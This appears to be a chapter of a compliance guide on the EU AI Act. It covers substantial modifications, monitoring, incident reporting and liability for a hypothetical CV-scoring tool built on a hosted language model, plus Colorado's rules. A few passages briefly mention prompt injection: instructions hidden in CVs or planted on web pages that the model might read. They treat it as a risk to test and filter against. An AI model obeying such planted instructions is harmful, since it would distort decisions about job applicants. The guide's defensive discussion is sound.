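Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

The hosted model is part of the CV tool, so a new model changes the system even if the firm's own code stays the same. The definition doesn't depend on who made the change or why, so a model the supplier replaces counts in the same way as one the firm chose after testing.

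Only changes made after release can require a new conformity assessment, but it can be unclear whether a trial counts as release. Schnurr points out that showing some users the output of an updated version could be either development work or the release of a modified system. The Act exempts development work before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 requires such testing to have a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people concerned, among other safeguards. A shadow trial on current applicants may count as real-world testing, because it is meant to check the tool on real cases. The firm should ask the authority before running one, or wait until the vacancies have closed and use the applications as ordinary test data.

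A change within a valid plan of predetermined changes is not a substantial modification, because the firm foresaw it. The firm therefore judges every later change against the initial assessment.

The intended purpose can change even if the technology does not. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This is very likely a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all the jobs it advertises, because the tool still performs the same listed use. The CV firm tested particular languages and types of job and named them in its instructions, so it should treat an extension to nurses as a new purpose, although a new model does not by itself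 change the purpose.

### What "affected" means when a model is better on average

In the firm's comparison, the new model was one point more accurate overall but 7.5 points less accurate for applicants over 50. Whether compliance is "affected" depends on how one interprets that word.

| Possible meaning of "affected" | Is this switch substantial? | Weakness of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The system no longer meets a requirement | Yes, because accuracy for people over 50 is below the firm's 84% minimum | A system that fails a requirement cannot pass a new assessment either |
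| The system meets a requirement to a different degree | Yes | Every measurable improvement would also be substantial |
| The old evidence no longer proves compliance | Yes | Every unplanned change of model would be substantial, even if new tests found no added risk |
| Somebody faces a greater risk than the firm assessed | Yes | Someone has to judge how much greater |

The last reading fits best with other EU product law. It also resembles the criteria Schnurr proposes for the Commission's guidelines: new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. For example, he says retraining that affects accuracy across subgroups can affect compliance. The gain for younger applicants does not cancel the loss for older ones, because discrimination harms particular people.

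Smaller declines are harder to judge. Suppose that among 1,100 women, a new model gets 55 decisions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 33 others. Accuracy falls by two points, from 88% to 86%, and McNemar's test gives 22²/88 = 5.5, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But in its initial assessment, the firm justified accepting any accuracy of at least 84% for each group. The new result is within the risk that the firm assessed, so this decline alone probably does not make the switch a substantial modification. The firm still has to publish the new figure because the old one is no longer accurate.

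A builder could abuse this by setting a minimum of 60% and calling every later decline foreseen. An authority could then challenge the minimum itself, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

### Comparable tests in other EU law

The Act takes the concept of substantial modification from general product law, which the Commission explains in its 2022 *Blue Guide*. As Schnurr summarises it, a changed product counts as new if three conditions hold: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and somebody makes the product available. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

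Under his rule of thumb, another practical sign is whether the change requires new protective measures. If the new model can decode scrambled instructions in a CV and the firm has to build a filter against them, the firm faces a hazard its first assessment did not cover.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar definition. The Commission published guidance on it in July 2026, which is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), reports that an update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects compliance. According to Schnurr, the March draft listed questions for each update, such as whether it enables new attacks or makes a known risk more likely or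 more harmful.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts, has published a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. The guidance concerns a transitional rule for devices certified under older law, so it is a closer model for the AI Act's exemption for existing systems than for Article 3(23).

| Test | What decides | Use for the CV tool | Limit |
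|---|---|---|---|
| *Blue Guide* | Whether the change takes the product outside its original risk assessment | Comparing a new model with the limits in the first assessment | Written for products in general |
| Cyber Resilience Act guidance | Whether an update creates or increases security risks | New tools, file types or kinds of attack | Does not cover unfair or inaccurate scores |
| Medical-device guidance | A flowchart with examples on both sides | A model for the firm's own decision procedure | Written for transitional rules on devices |

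Schnurr recommends similar lists of examples for the AI Act, and technical thresholds where feasible. Until the Commission provides them, a builder can use these tests to support its reasoning, but none of the tests establishes compliance with the Act.

### Which evidence the firm can reuse

A substantial modification requires a full new assessment, but according to Schnurr, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or write new documentation under the *Blue Guide* for aspects the modification does not affect. Orrick reports the same rule in the Cyber Resilience Act guidance.

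The firm needs a reason for treating a test as unaffected by a change. The model produces every score, so a new model affects every test that uses scores. A new entry in the diploma table mainly affects people who hold that diploma.

| Evidence | New model | Reworded prompt | New diploma entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applications and the panel's judgements | Reuse | Reuse, if the prompt's author has not seen them | Reuse |
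| Accuracy, overall and by group | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat for holders |
| Rewritten CVs and hidden instructions | Repeat | Repeat | Reuse |
| Truth of the stated reasons | Repeat | Repeat | Check a sample of holders |
| Planted-error study | Repeat with the new model's errors | Repeat if the errors or reasons have changed noticeably | Reuse |
| Pause button | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Quality management procedures | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |

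The reference applications are the most expensive item in the table and the easiest to reuse, but the firm should still check that they resemble current applications. Orrick notes that simply repeating the same tests is not enough under the Cyber Resilience Act, because new threats may require new tests. Updating the tests when needed makes sense here too.

### Applying the test to common changes

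| Change | Substantial modification? | Who must act | What they must show again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch to a model that the firm tested in the first assessment, within the plan | No | Builder | That the model passes the plan's tests |
| A switch that pushes accuracy for a group below the minimum | Yes | Builder, which must repair the fault before release | All results that depend on the scores |
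| A new ability to search the web while scoring | Yes, if the builder turns it on and did not assess it before | Builder | Risks, data, logs, security, oversight and all scores |
| A reworded prompt | Usually not, if results stay within the assessed limits | Builder | All results that depend on the scores |
| A new criterion in the prompt | Probably | Builder, or an employer that adds it | The reason for the criterion, and its effect on each group |
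| A forced move to a model that the firm has not assessed | Yes, if it adds risk; otherwise disputed | Builder | The same as for any other new model |
| Many small updates | Possibly, when taken together | Builder | A comparison with the version it originally assessed |
| An update to another system that feeds this one | Perhaps not for either system | Both providers and the deployer | That the receiving system still works with the new input |

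If the firm blocks a new model's web search, it can treat the model like any other replacement. If it allows web search, the model might read an applicant's social media posts or find a page with instructions planted for it. Schnurr gives adding external tools and greater autonomy as an example of a change that can affect compliance. Bundling web search with a security fix would not help the firm argue that it needs no new conformity assessment. Under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, it doesn't matter whether a feature update comes separately or with a security update, and the AI Act gives no reason to distinguish between the two.

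Employers can also modify the tool, and they become its provider under Article 25(1)(b) if the modification is substantial. Schnurr describes an HR department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist threshold through the vendor's own settings page. If the CV firm tested thresholds from 60 to 80, it foresaw an employer's choice of 65. But if the page accepts any number, an employer could become the provider by choosing a threshold the firm never assessed, or an authority could blame the firm for allowing that choice. The firm should restrict the page to the range it tested.

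When a supplier retires a model and forces a switch to a new one, the builder probably remains the provider of its hiring tool. Article 25(1)(b), read literally, might make the supplier the provider of every hiring tool whose requests it redirects, because the supplier made the change. But the supplier changed its own general service, while the builder chose to depend on that service and sells the result under its own name. The retirement date does not extend the builder's deadline. If the new model needs an assessment that the builder cannot finish in time, the tool has to stop scoring.

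### Small updates that add up

Suppose the firm makes six small changes in a year, such as rewording the prompt and updating the software that reads PDFs. Each reverses 3% of the decisions on the reference applications. If no change affects the same applicant twice, 18% of decisions now differ from those in the original assessment. If each change affects applicants at random, some decisions change back and the figure is lower:

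(1 − (1 − 2 × 0.03)^6) / 2 = 15.5%

Both figures exceed the 13% that the new model reversed in one step. The change plan's fixed limits would catch a gradual fall in accuracy, but not this kind of drift if the total number of errors stayed the same.

The firm should therefore also compare each version with the 1,000 decisions stored from the first assessment, which may be the only record of the original version's behaviour once the supplier has retired the model. The firm needs to subtract the rate of chance differences, measured in repeated runs, from the share of decisions that differ. It could decide in advance to carry out a new assessment if the remainder exceeds 10% or if any group's result falls below the minimum.

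Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a similar safeguard, a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial change, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. For the CV tool the extra work is small, because the firm already reruns the reference applications for every change.

### Linked systems

Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output. A's provider then updates its model within a plan of predetermined changes, and the new version is more accurate for elderly patients.

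A's update is probably not a substantial modification, but it can make C worse. Suppose the old version of A classed 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, and the new version moves 70 of them to low risk and 30 others to high risk. Those 70 patients now get less sensitive alarms. C's vendor tested these alarms only on patients whom the old version had classed as low-risk, so nobody knows how well they work for these 70.

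C's code and weights are the same as before, so it is doubtful that C has undergone a "change". Its provider still has to act, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 72 also requires monitoring after release to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But C's provider may not know about the update, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify how firms should notify one another of modifications.

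Only the hospital is sure to know which systems it has connected. It should require advance notice of updates from all four vendors and keep the old version of A until the vendors of B and C have tested the new one. C's instructions should name the versions of A with which its vendor tested it. The hospital could then see immediately when an update to A takes C outside its tested conditions. D's vendor needs the same information about C.

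### Systems already on the market

A hiring tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 keeps its exemption under Article 111(2) until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 amendments, the exemption lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". A significant design change after that date triggers full compliance, including a conformity assessment. The article as enacted in 2024 also gave systems intended for public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

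The recital leaves it unclear whether small changes end the exemption, because it refers both to an "unchanged" design and to a "significant change". The article itself requires a significant change, so correcting a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen should not end the exemption. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

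That equation does not fully fit an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment in which the provider could have foreseen a change. A builder that wants to rely on the exemption should therefore record its tool's exact design and test results just before 2 December 2027. Otherwise, it will struggle to prove later that the design has stayed the same.

It is an open question whether the exemption ends when the supplier retires the model. The builder can argue that "design" means the tool's purpose, structure and criteria, and that the builder has only replaced an unavailable part. The guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act offers some support, since Orrick reports that a repair is not necessarily a substantial modification if the purpose, functions and level of risk stay the same. But the model determines how the tool judges every applicant, so it is hard to call the model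 a minor part. The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption for spare parts also covers only parts identical to the original, and a newer language model is not identical.

A model's retirement alone probably does not end the exemption, but a replacement that significantly changes the tool's behaviour or risks probably does. The new model in the firm's comparison would end it because of the decline among older applicants. To keep the exemption, a builder would have to show that its new model has no such effect, which requires many of the tests it hoped to avoid.

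The exemption may not last long. If the firm launches the tool in March 2027 on a model released that month, and the supplier retires the model after 12 to 18 months, the firm will have to decide between March and September 2028 whether replacing it ends the exemption. Switching to a newer model in November 2027 would only postpone the problem, though the switch itself would not count because it comes before the December date. A builder that runs downloaded weights has a much stronger claim to the exemption because it can keep using the same model.

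If the firm lost the exemption, it would need a complete technical file and conformity assessment before releasing the replacement, possibly with only 60 days' notice from its supplier. The employers' duties as deployers would also start. Orrick reports that under the Cyber Resilience Act, substantially modifying an older product does not oblige anyone to bring the whole product into compliance, but Recital 39 of the AI Act amendments does not offer such partial compliance. The firm should prepare the full file by December 2027 even if it expects to be exempt.

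### How strict the threshold should be

Schnurr argues for a lenient threshold. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if too many updates required a new assessment, firms might put off improvements to avoid the work. Monitoring duties apply to minor updates even without a new assessment. Some of the series' corporate supporters would benefit from a lenient threshold, but frequent reassessment would be a real burden. At 40 hours each, monthly self-assessments would take the CV firm 480 hours a year on top of testing, about a quarter of one employee's time. For a medical device, waiting months for a notified body could keep patients on a less accurate version.

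The case for a strict threshold is that the builder judges whether its own change is substantial, and nobody outside the firm normally sees its reasoning. If the answer depends on measured effects, a builder that tests less will find fewer substantial modifications. A firm that never measured accuracy for people over 50 would see only the one-point improvement and release the new model without an assessment. A new model may also behave in ways that the old tests were not designed to detect.

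The guidelines could presume that certain changes are substantial unless the provider proves otherwise. These changes might include switching to a model that the first assessment did not cover, adding a scoring criterion or a new source of data about applicants, and giving the system access to external tools. The presumption would not apply to corrected table entries and security fixes, as long as the tests showed no decline. Providers would then gain nothing by testing less, and they could continue routine maintenance without a new declaration each time.

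The CV firm can adopt this rule now. For each change, it should record what changed, who decided whether it was substantial and why, and which earlier evidence the firm reused. A reviewer can pick five changes from the list in the technical file and ask for these records. If the firm classed all five as minor but has no group results for any of them, it had no sound basis for its decisions.

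## Monitoring in use, reporting incidents and bearing liability

After release, the builder must record what the CV tool does, watch for declines in its performance, correct faults and report serious ones. If a product injures someone, its maker may also have to pay compensation.

For hiring tools, the duties on logs and corrective action in Articles 12, 19 and 20 start on 2 December 2027. But Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX, which the 2026 amendments did not postpone. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance on incidents, gave August 2026 as the start of reporting. The starting date for monitoring and reporting is therefore open to the same dispute as that of the right to an explanation in Article 86. This dispute also has little practical effect for now, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

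### What to log

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring by both the builder and the deployer. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the firm behind the CV tool has to decide what to log. It should record enough for someone outside the firm to reconstruct any single decision.

| Recorded for each CV | Question it answers |
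|---|---|
| Time, vacancy and a code for the applicant | Which decision is in dispute? |
| The text extracted from the file | Did the tool read the CV correctly? |
| The complete request, with the prompt's version | What did the model receive? |
| Diploma entries retrieved, and the table's version | Did the tool recognise the qualification? |
| Model name requested, version named in the reply, settings | Which model gave the score? |
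| Every reply, including failed attempts | Did the code read the score correctly? |
| Threshold and code version | Why did this score lead to rejection? |
| What the recruiter opened and changed, and when | Did a person take part? |

Only the supplier can record which servers handled a request, what a content filter did, which instructions the supplier added, and any reasoning that the API does not return. The firm also relies on the supplier to state the correct version name in the reply. The firm should store the supplier's ID for each request, if the API returns one, so that the supplier can look up its own record. The firm has to ask quickly, because the supplier may delete that record long before an applicant complains.

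The firm could keep the logs beyond the six-month minimum, until applicants in the countries where it sells the tool can no longer bring a claim, then delete them and keep only anonymous totals. A complaint or suspected incident should stop the automatic deletion of the records concerned.

Article 19 covers only logs under the builder's control. If an employer runs the tool on its own servers, the employer has to keep the logs, and the builder can monitor the tool only if the employer shares data. The contract should require the employer to share it.

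A reviewer can test the logs by picking an applicant whom the tool rejected four months ago. The firm should be able to produce the exact request, the diploma entries and the model version within an hour.

### Signals that call for action

Article 72 requires the builder to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout the system's life. Waiting for complaints is not enough, especially in hiring, where rejected applicants rarely learn what went wrong. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements apply to hiring tools. EU legislators made the template voluntary so that firms can adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

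The CV firm's plan might include these signals:

| Signal | When the firm investigates | Possible false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants shortlisted | Below 20% or above 28% of 600 applicants | An unusual mix of vacancies | A model that shortlists the usual number of people, but the wrong ones |
| Rejections overruled in random samples | More than six of 30 | A new recruiter with different standards | Errors that recruiters make too |
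| Scores of the 50 daily CVs | Any score outside its usual range | Chance variation | New kinds of CV, and faults at other times of day |
| Missing or unreadable replies | More than 1% in a day | A short outage | Wrong scores in the right format |
| Complaints | Every complaint that names a checkable fault | An applicant who was in fact unsuitable | Most errors |

The limits for the first signal come from the firm's original test, in which the tool shortlisted 24% of applicants. With 600 applicants, chance alone moves that share by up to about 3.4 percentage points in 95% of samples, and by more if a few large vacancies account for most of the applicants.

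Selection rates for particular groups can mislead even when the samples are large. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of applicants for payroll jobs and 10% for marketing jobs, whether they are men or women. In March, 200 women apply for payroll jobs and 100 for marketing jobs, so it shortlists 70 of 300, or 23%. In April the numbers are reversed, and it shortlists 50 of 300, or 17%. The rate for women has fallen even though the tool has not changed, so the firm should compare men and women within each vacancy before it combines the results.

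The override signal will often miss a rise in wrong rejections if the firm checks one vacancy at a time. On the firm's earlier figures, about 8% of applicants who score below 65 are suitable. If recruiters recognise all of them and overrule no other rejections, a sample of 30 will contain more than six overruled rejections, enough to trigger the alarm, in only about 0.8% of vacancies. But if the share of wrong rejections doubles to 16%, the alarm will still go off in only about one vacancy in five. Pooling ten vacancies works much better, because the firm would expect 24 overruled rejections among 300 and would see about 48 if the share had doubled.

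The firm should run the daily CVs at different times. If it always runs them at six in the morning, it may miss a fault that appears only when the supplier's servers are busy.

When a signal persists, the firm should rerun its reference applications and compare the decisions with the stored ones. Before raising the alarm limit because earlier alarms were false, it should check how many real faults the new limit would miss.

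### Correcting faults

Under Article 20, a builder that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the builder must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if no one has yet been harmed.

Stopping a hosted tool is easy, because the firm can switch off scoring for every employer at once. It then has to rescore the affected applicants, as it would after withdrawing a faulty model version.

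### When a fault is a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Of these harms, a hiring tool is most likely to cause the last, through discrimination.

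The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) classes a system's failure to reach the performance stated in its technical file as a malfunction. A fall in the CV tool's accuracy from 87% to 80% would therefore be a malfunction, but it would be a serious incident only if it led to a listed harm. That harm can be indirect, as when a tool discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only those who pass. The Commission had to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but as far as public reports show, no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

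The draft would make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The Act does not mention scale, and its definition uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for this one. The European Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That concern is sensible, but a court could apply the Act's wording instead, and the draft does not specify how many people must be affected for the scale to be large.

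If one applicant loses points because a diploma is missing from the table, the firm can add the diploma and rescore the application. If the tool has rejected forty holders of Portuguese diplomas for the same reason, it may have discriminated indirectly by ethnic origin, and the firm should report the incident.

The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* are outer limits. The builder must report as soon as it has established that a causal link is at least reasonably likely.

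| Event | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

One kind of widespread infringement is the same unlawful practice by one firm harming people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. A faulty model that scores job applicants in Germany, France and Portugal could qualify. But the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether equal treatment at work counts. The firm can avoid the question by sending a first report within two days, because Article 73 allows an incomplete report followed by a complete one.

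Under the draft, an employer that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to inform the builder. If the builder does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer must take over the builder's reporting duties. A builder with twelve staff therefore needs a contact address that somebody checks at weekends. A reviewer could test this by sending a message on a Friday evening and timing the reply.

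### Preserving the evidence

After reporting an incident, the builder must investigate without delay. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such alterations.

This can conflict with the duty to correct a fault immediately. If the firm returns to the old model at once, it may destroy the conditions that produced the error. It can usually do both by working in this order:

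1. Stop scoring and suspend the deletion of logs.
2. Copy the prompt, code, diploma table and settings.
3. Rerun the affected CVs several times on the same model version and store the replies.
4. Tell the authority what happened and what the firm intends to change.
5. Make the change.

Article 73 requires the firm to inform the authority but does not require it to wait for permission, so all this can happen in a day. The reruns come early because the firm cannot stop the supplier from changing or retiring the model during the investigation. The firm should also ask the supplier to keep its own records of the affected requests.

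The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies request the builder's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the builder if necessary.

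Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system for injuries. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, as some financial firms do.

### Who enforces the rules

National authorities supervise most independent builders. Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model.

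| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV tool that an independent firm builds on a supplier's model | National authority |
| CV tool that the model supplier sells itself | AI Office |
| Medical device whose maker also developed the model | National authority |
| Credit-scoring tool that a bank builds on its own model | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| CV tool integrated into a designated very large online platform, such as LinkedIn | AI Office |

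National authorities also supervise systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, law enforcement and border management, even if one organisation developed both the model and the system. They still supervise an employer that buys a CV tool from a model supplier, although the AI Office supervises the supplier. A builder that fine-tuned a model heavily enough to become its provider could arguably come under the AI Office's supervision as well, since it would then provide both the model and the system.

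Builders supervised by the AI Office send their incident reports to it. The European Union's amendments let the Office enter business premises, order firms to keep data and recover the full cost of its enforcement from a firm that broke the rules. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a firm disobeys a decision. A national authority that suspects an infringement outside its competence can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

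### Fines, including for uncooperative suppliers

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching most duties concerning high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. Small and medium-sized firms pay at most the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up.

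If the CV firm has a turnover of €2 million, it can be fined at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk duties. An order to withdraw its only product would probably hurt it more.

The amendments penalise suppliers that fail to cooperate. They added Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the maximum for a model supplier with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. But the new entry refers to "providers and operators", so a company that supplies only a search service or a dataset may fall outside it.

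The list of finable duties includes keeping logs and taking corrective action, but not Articles 72 and 73. National law therefore determines the penalty for an independent builder that reports an incident late. The AI Office can fine the firms it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

### Compensation for defective products

Fines do not compensate anyone, but under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving fault. The EU has had such rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive expressly includes software and AI, even if customers use them only over the internet.

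The EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but a correction moved the date a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The builder is the manufacturer of the finished application. A component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective, so an injured person could sue the builder, the model supplier or both. Either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. A small builder whose contract gives it no practical way to recover anything from the supplier could bear the whole loss.

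Suppose a hospital's triage tool moves to a new model version, which wrongly classes a patient as low-risk. The tool's builder normally has a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, which includes updates by others that it authorised or consented to. If the builder uses a model name that always points to the newest release, it has arguably consented to each release in advance. If the supplier rerouted a pinned version without notice, the builder has a better argument that the update was outside its control, although it also chose to depend on that supplier.

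Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Reed Smith add that a firm may have to organise its evidence into an understandable form instead of handing over raw files. The index of claims in the technical file would help with this, but it would also show the injured person which tests the firm left out.

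### Which harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. It covers property damage of any amount (Covington, 2025) but not purely financial losses. For example, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

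A wrongful rejection for a job therefore usually falls outside the directive. The applicant loses a chance of earning a salary, which is a financial loss, and under recital 24 discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed might have a claim, but would still have to establish that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the illness.

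Rejected applicants can also sue the employer under national discrimination law, where the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. They can claim compensation under the GDPR for unlawful use of their data. In either case the employer will need the builder's logs, and may try to recover its losses from the builder under their contract. That contract is probably a greater financial risk to the CV firm than the directive.

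The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for a rejected applicant, who can complain and seek an explanation under the Act but cannot get compensation through it.

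### Which countries have implemented the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, most had not finished:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
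| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

More states may have finished since. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Germany's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), contains a new Product Liability Act. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private firm. The older national law still applies, and courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

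National laws will also differ. Germany keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, while Finland excludes it. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a builder cannot use it merely because its supplier kept a known fault secret. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier for injured people to rely on a presumption that a complex product was defective. A builder of medical software should check the law in every country where it sells, and ask its insurer whether its policy covers injuries caused by a model update.

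## How the duties differ in the United States and South Korea

Suppose the firm also sells the CV tool to employers in Denver, Los Angeles and Seoul, and sells lenders there a second version that scores loan applicants. None of the laws below requires a conformity assessment. The American rules mostly concern what employers and lenders must tell people, and the main ones in Colorado and California start on 1 January 2027.

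### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the state delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and the law was challenged in a federal lawsuit. The Colorado General Assembly then replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

That date is not certain. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit, brought by the AI company xAI, could delay the new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline, so a builder should plan for it. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by then. The state published a draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and the final wording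 may differ from both.

The new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Both versions of the tool qualify. FDA-regulated medical devices are exempt.

The firm is a "developer" because it sells such a tool, and the employer or lender is the "deployer". A company that makes a component is also a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in such a tool, unless the builder integrated it without the company's actual knowledge. A supplier that sells a general-purpose model and never mentions hiring is probably not a developer. The builder's letter asking for written consent could change that, because the supplier would then know about the tool and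 might have contracted for that use.

A disclaimer is more effective at keeping a system outside the law in Colorado than under the European Commission's draft guidelines. A chat assistant falls outside Colorado's law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. An employer that builds a tool only for its own use is not a developer under that law, though it still has a deployer's duties. In the EU, the same employer would have to carry out a conformity assessment.

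The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), has a "midstream developer" category that seems written for firms like this one. A midstream developer builds someone else's technology into its own product, and the draft's example is a company whose application uses third-party language models. It must obtain the upstream developers' documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on to customers. But if the model supplier is not a developer, it has no duty to write that documentation, so the builder may have little to pass on except what the supplier provides for the EU.

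### Testing and explanation in Colorado

The Colorado law does not require testing. Developers must give deployers a statement of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as the developers know them, the tool's known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. A firm that never compared the tool's results across age groups has no "known" limitation to disclose about older applicants, so the law gives firms an incentive not to test.

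Discrimination law partly corrects this. If an applicant sues, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their share in the violation. The law voids contract clauses that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a firm that sold a tool it had never tested for bias cannot make employers cover its losses.

The duty to explain is stricter than in the EU in one respect, because the deployer must write within 30 days to everyone who receives an adverse decision, without waiting for a request. The letter must describe the decision, the tool's part in it and the person's rights, and explain how to find out the tool's name, version, developer and data sources.

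The August draft would also require the deployer to give the person the specific principal reasons for the decision, and their score if the decision relied on one. A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would be in breach. For a vacancy with 152 rejections, the employer would have to send up to 152 letters. If it copied the tool's reasons into them, about 11 would contain a false reason, based on the firm's earlier figures.

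Federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. They can use the same notice in Colorado if they add the other items the state requires, such as how to request a human review.

A reviewer can compare ten random letters with the logs, as in the EU, and also check that each went out within 30 days.

### Human review in Colorado

Anyone who receives an adverse decision can request a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to overrule the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must look at the primary evidence, here the CV, and not default to the score.

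The August draft would also require a reviewer who did not make the original decision, whenever feasible. It would forbid the use of automated tools in the review and set a 45-day limit. Whether a review is reasonable would depend partly on the employer's size and the cost of the review, and an employer would have to prove that a review is unreasonable.

The recruiters' checks that the firm designed for the EU take place before rejections go out and cover only some of the rejected CVs, so they cannot replace a review that an applicant requests afterwards. The checks and the review may still interact. Fisher Phillips noted that the state was choosing between two tests of influence, and that the choice would determine whether some common recruiting tools fall under the law. Under the October draft, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker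 reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it.

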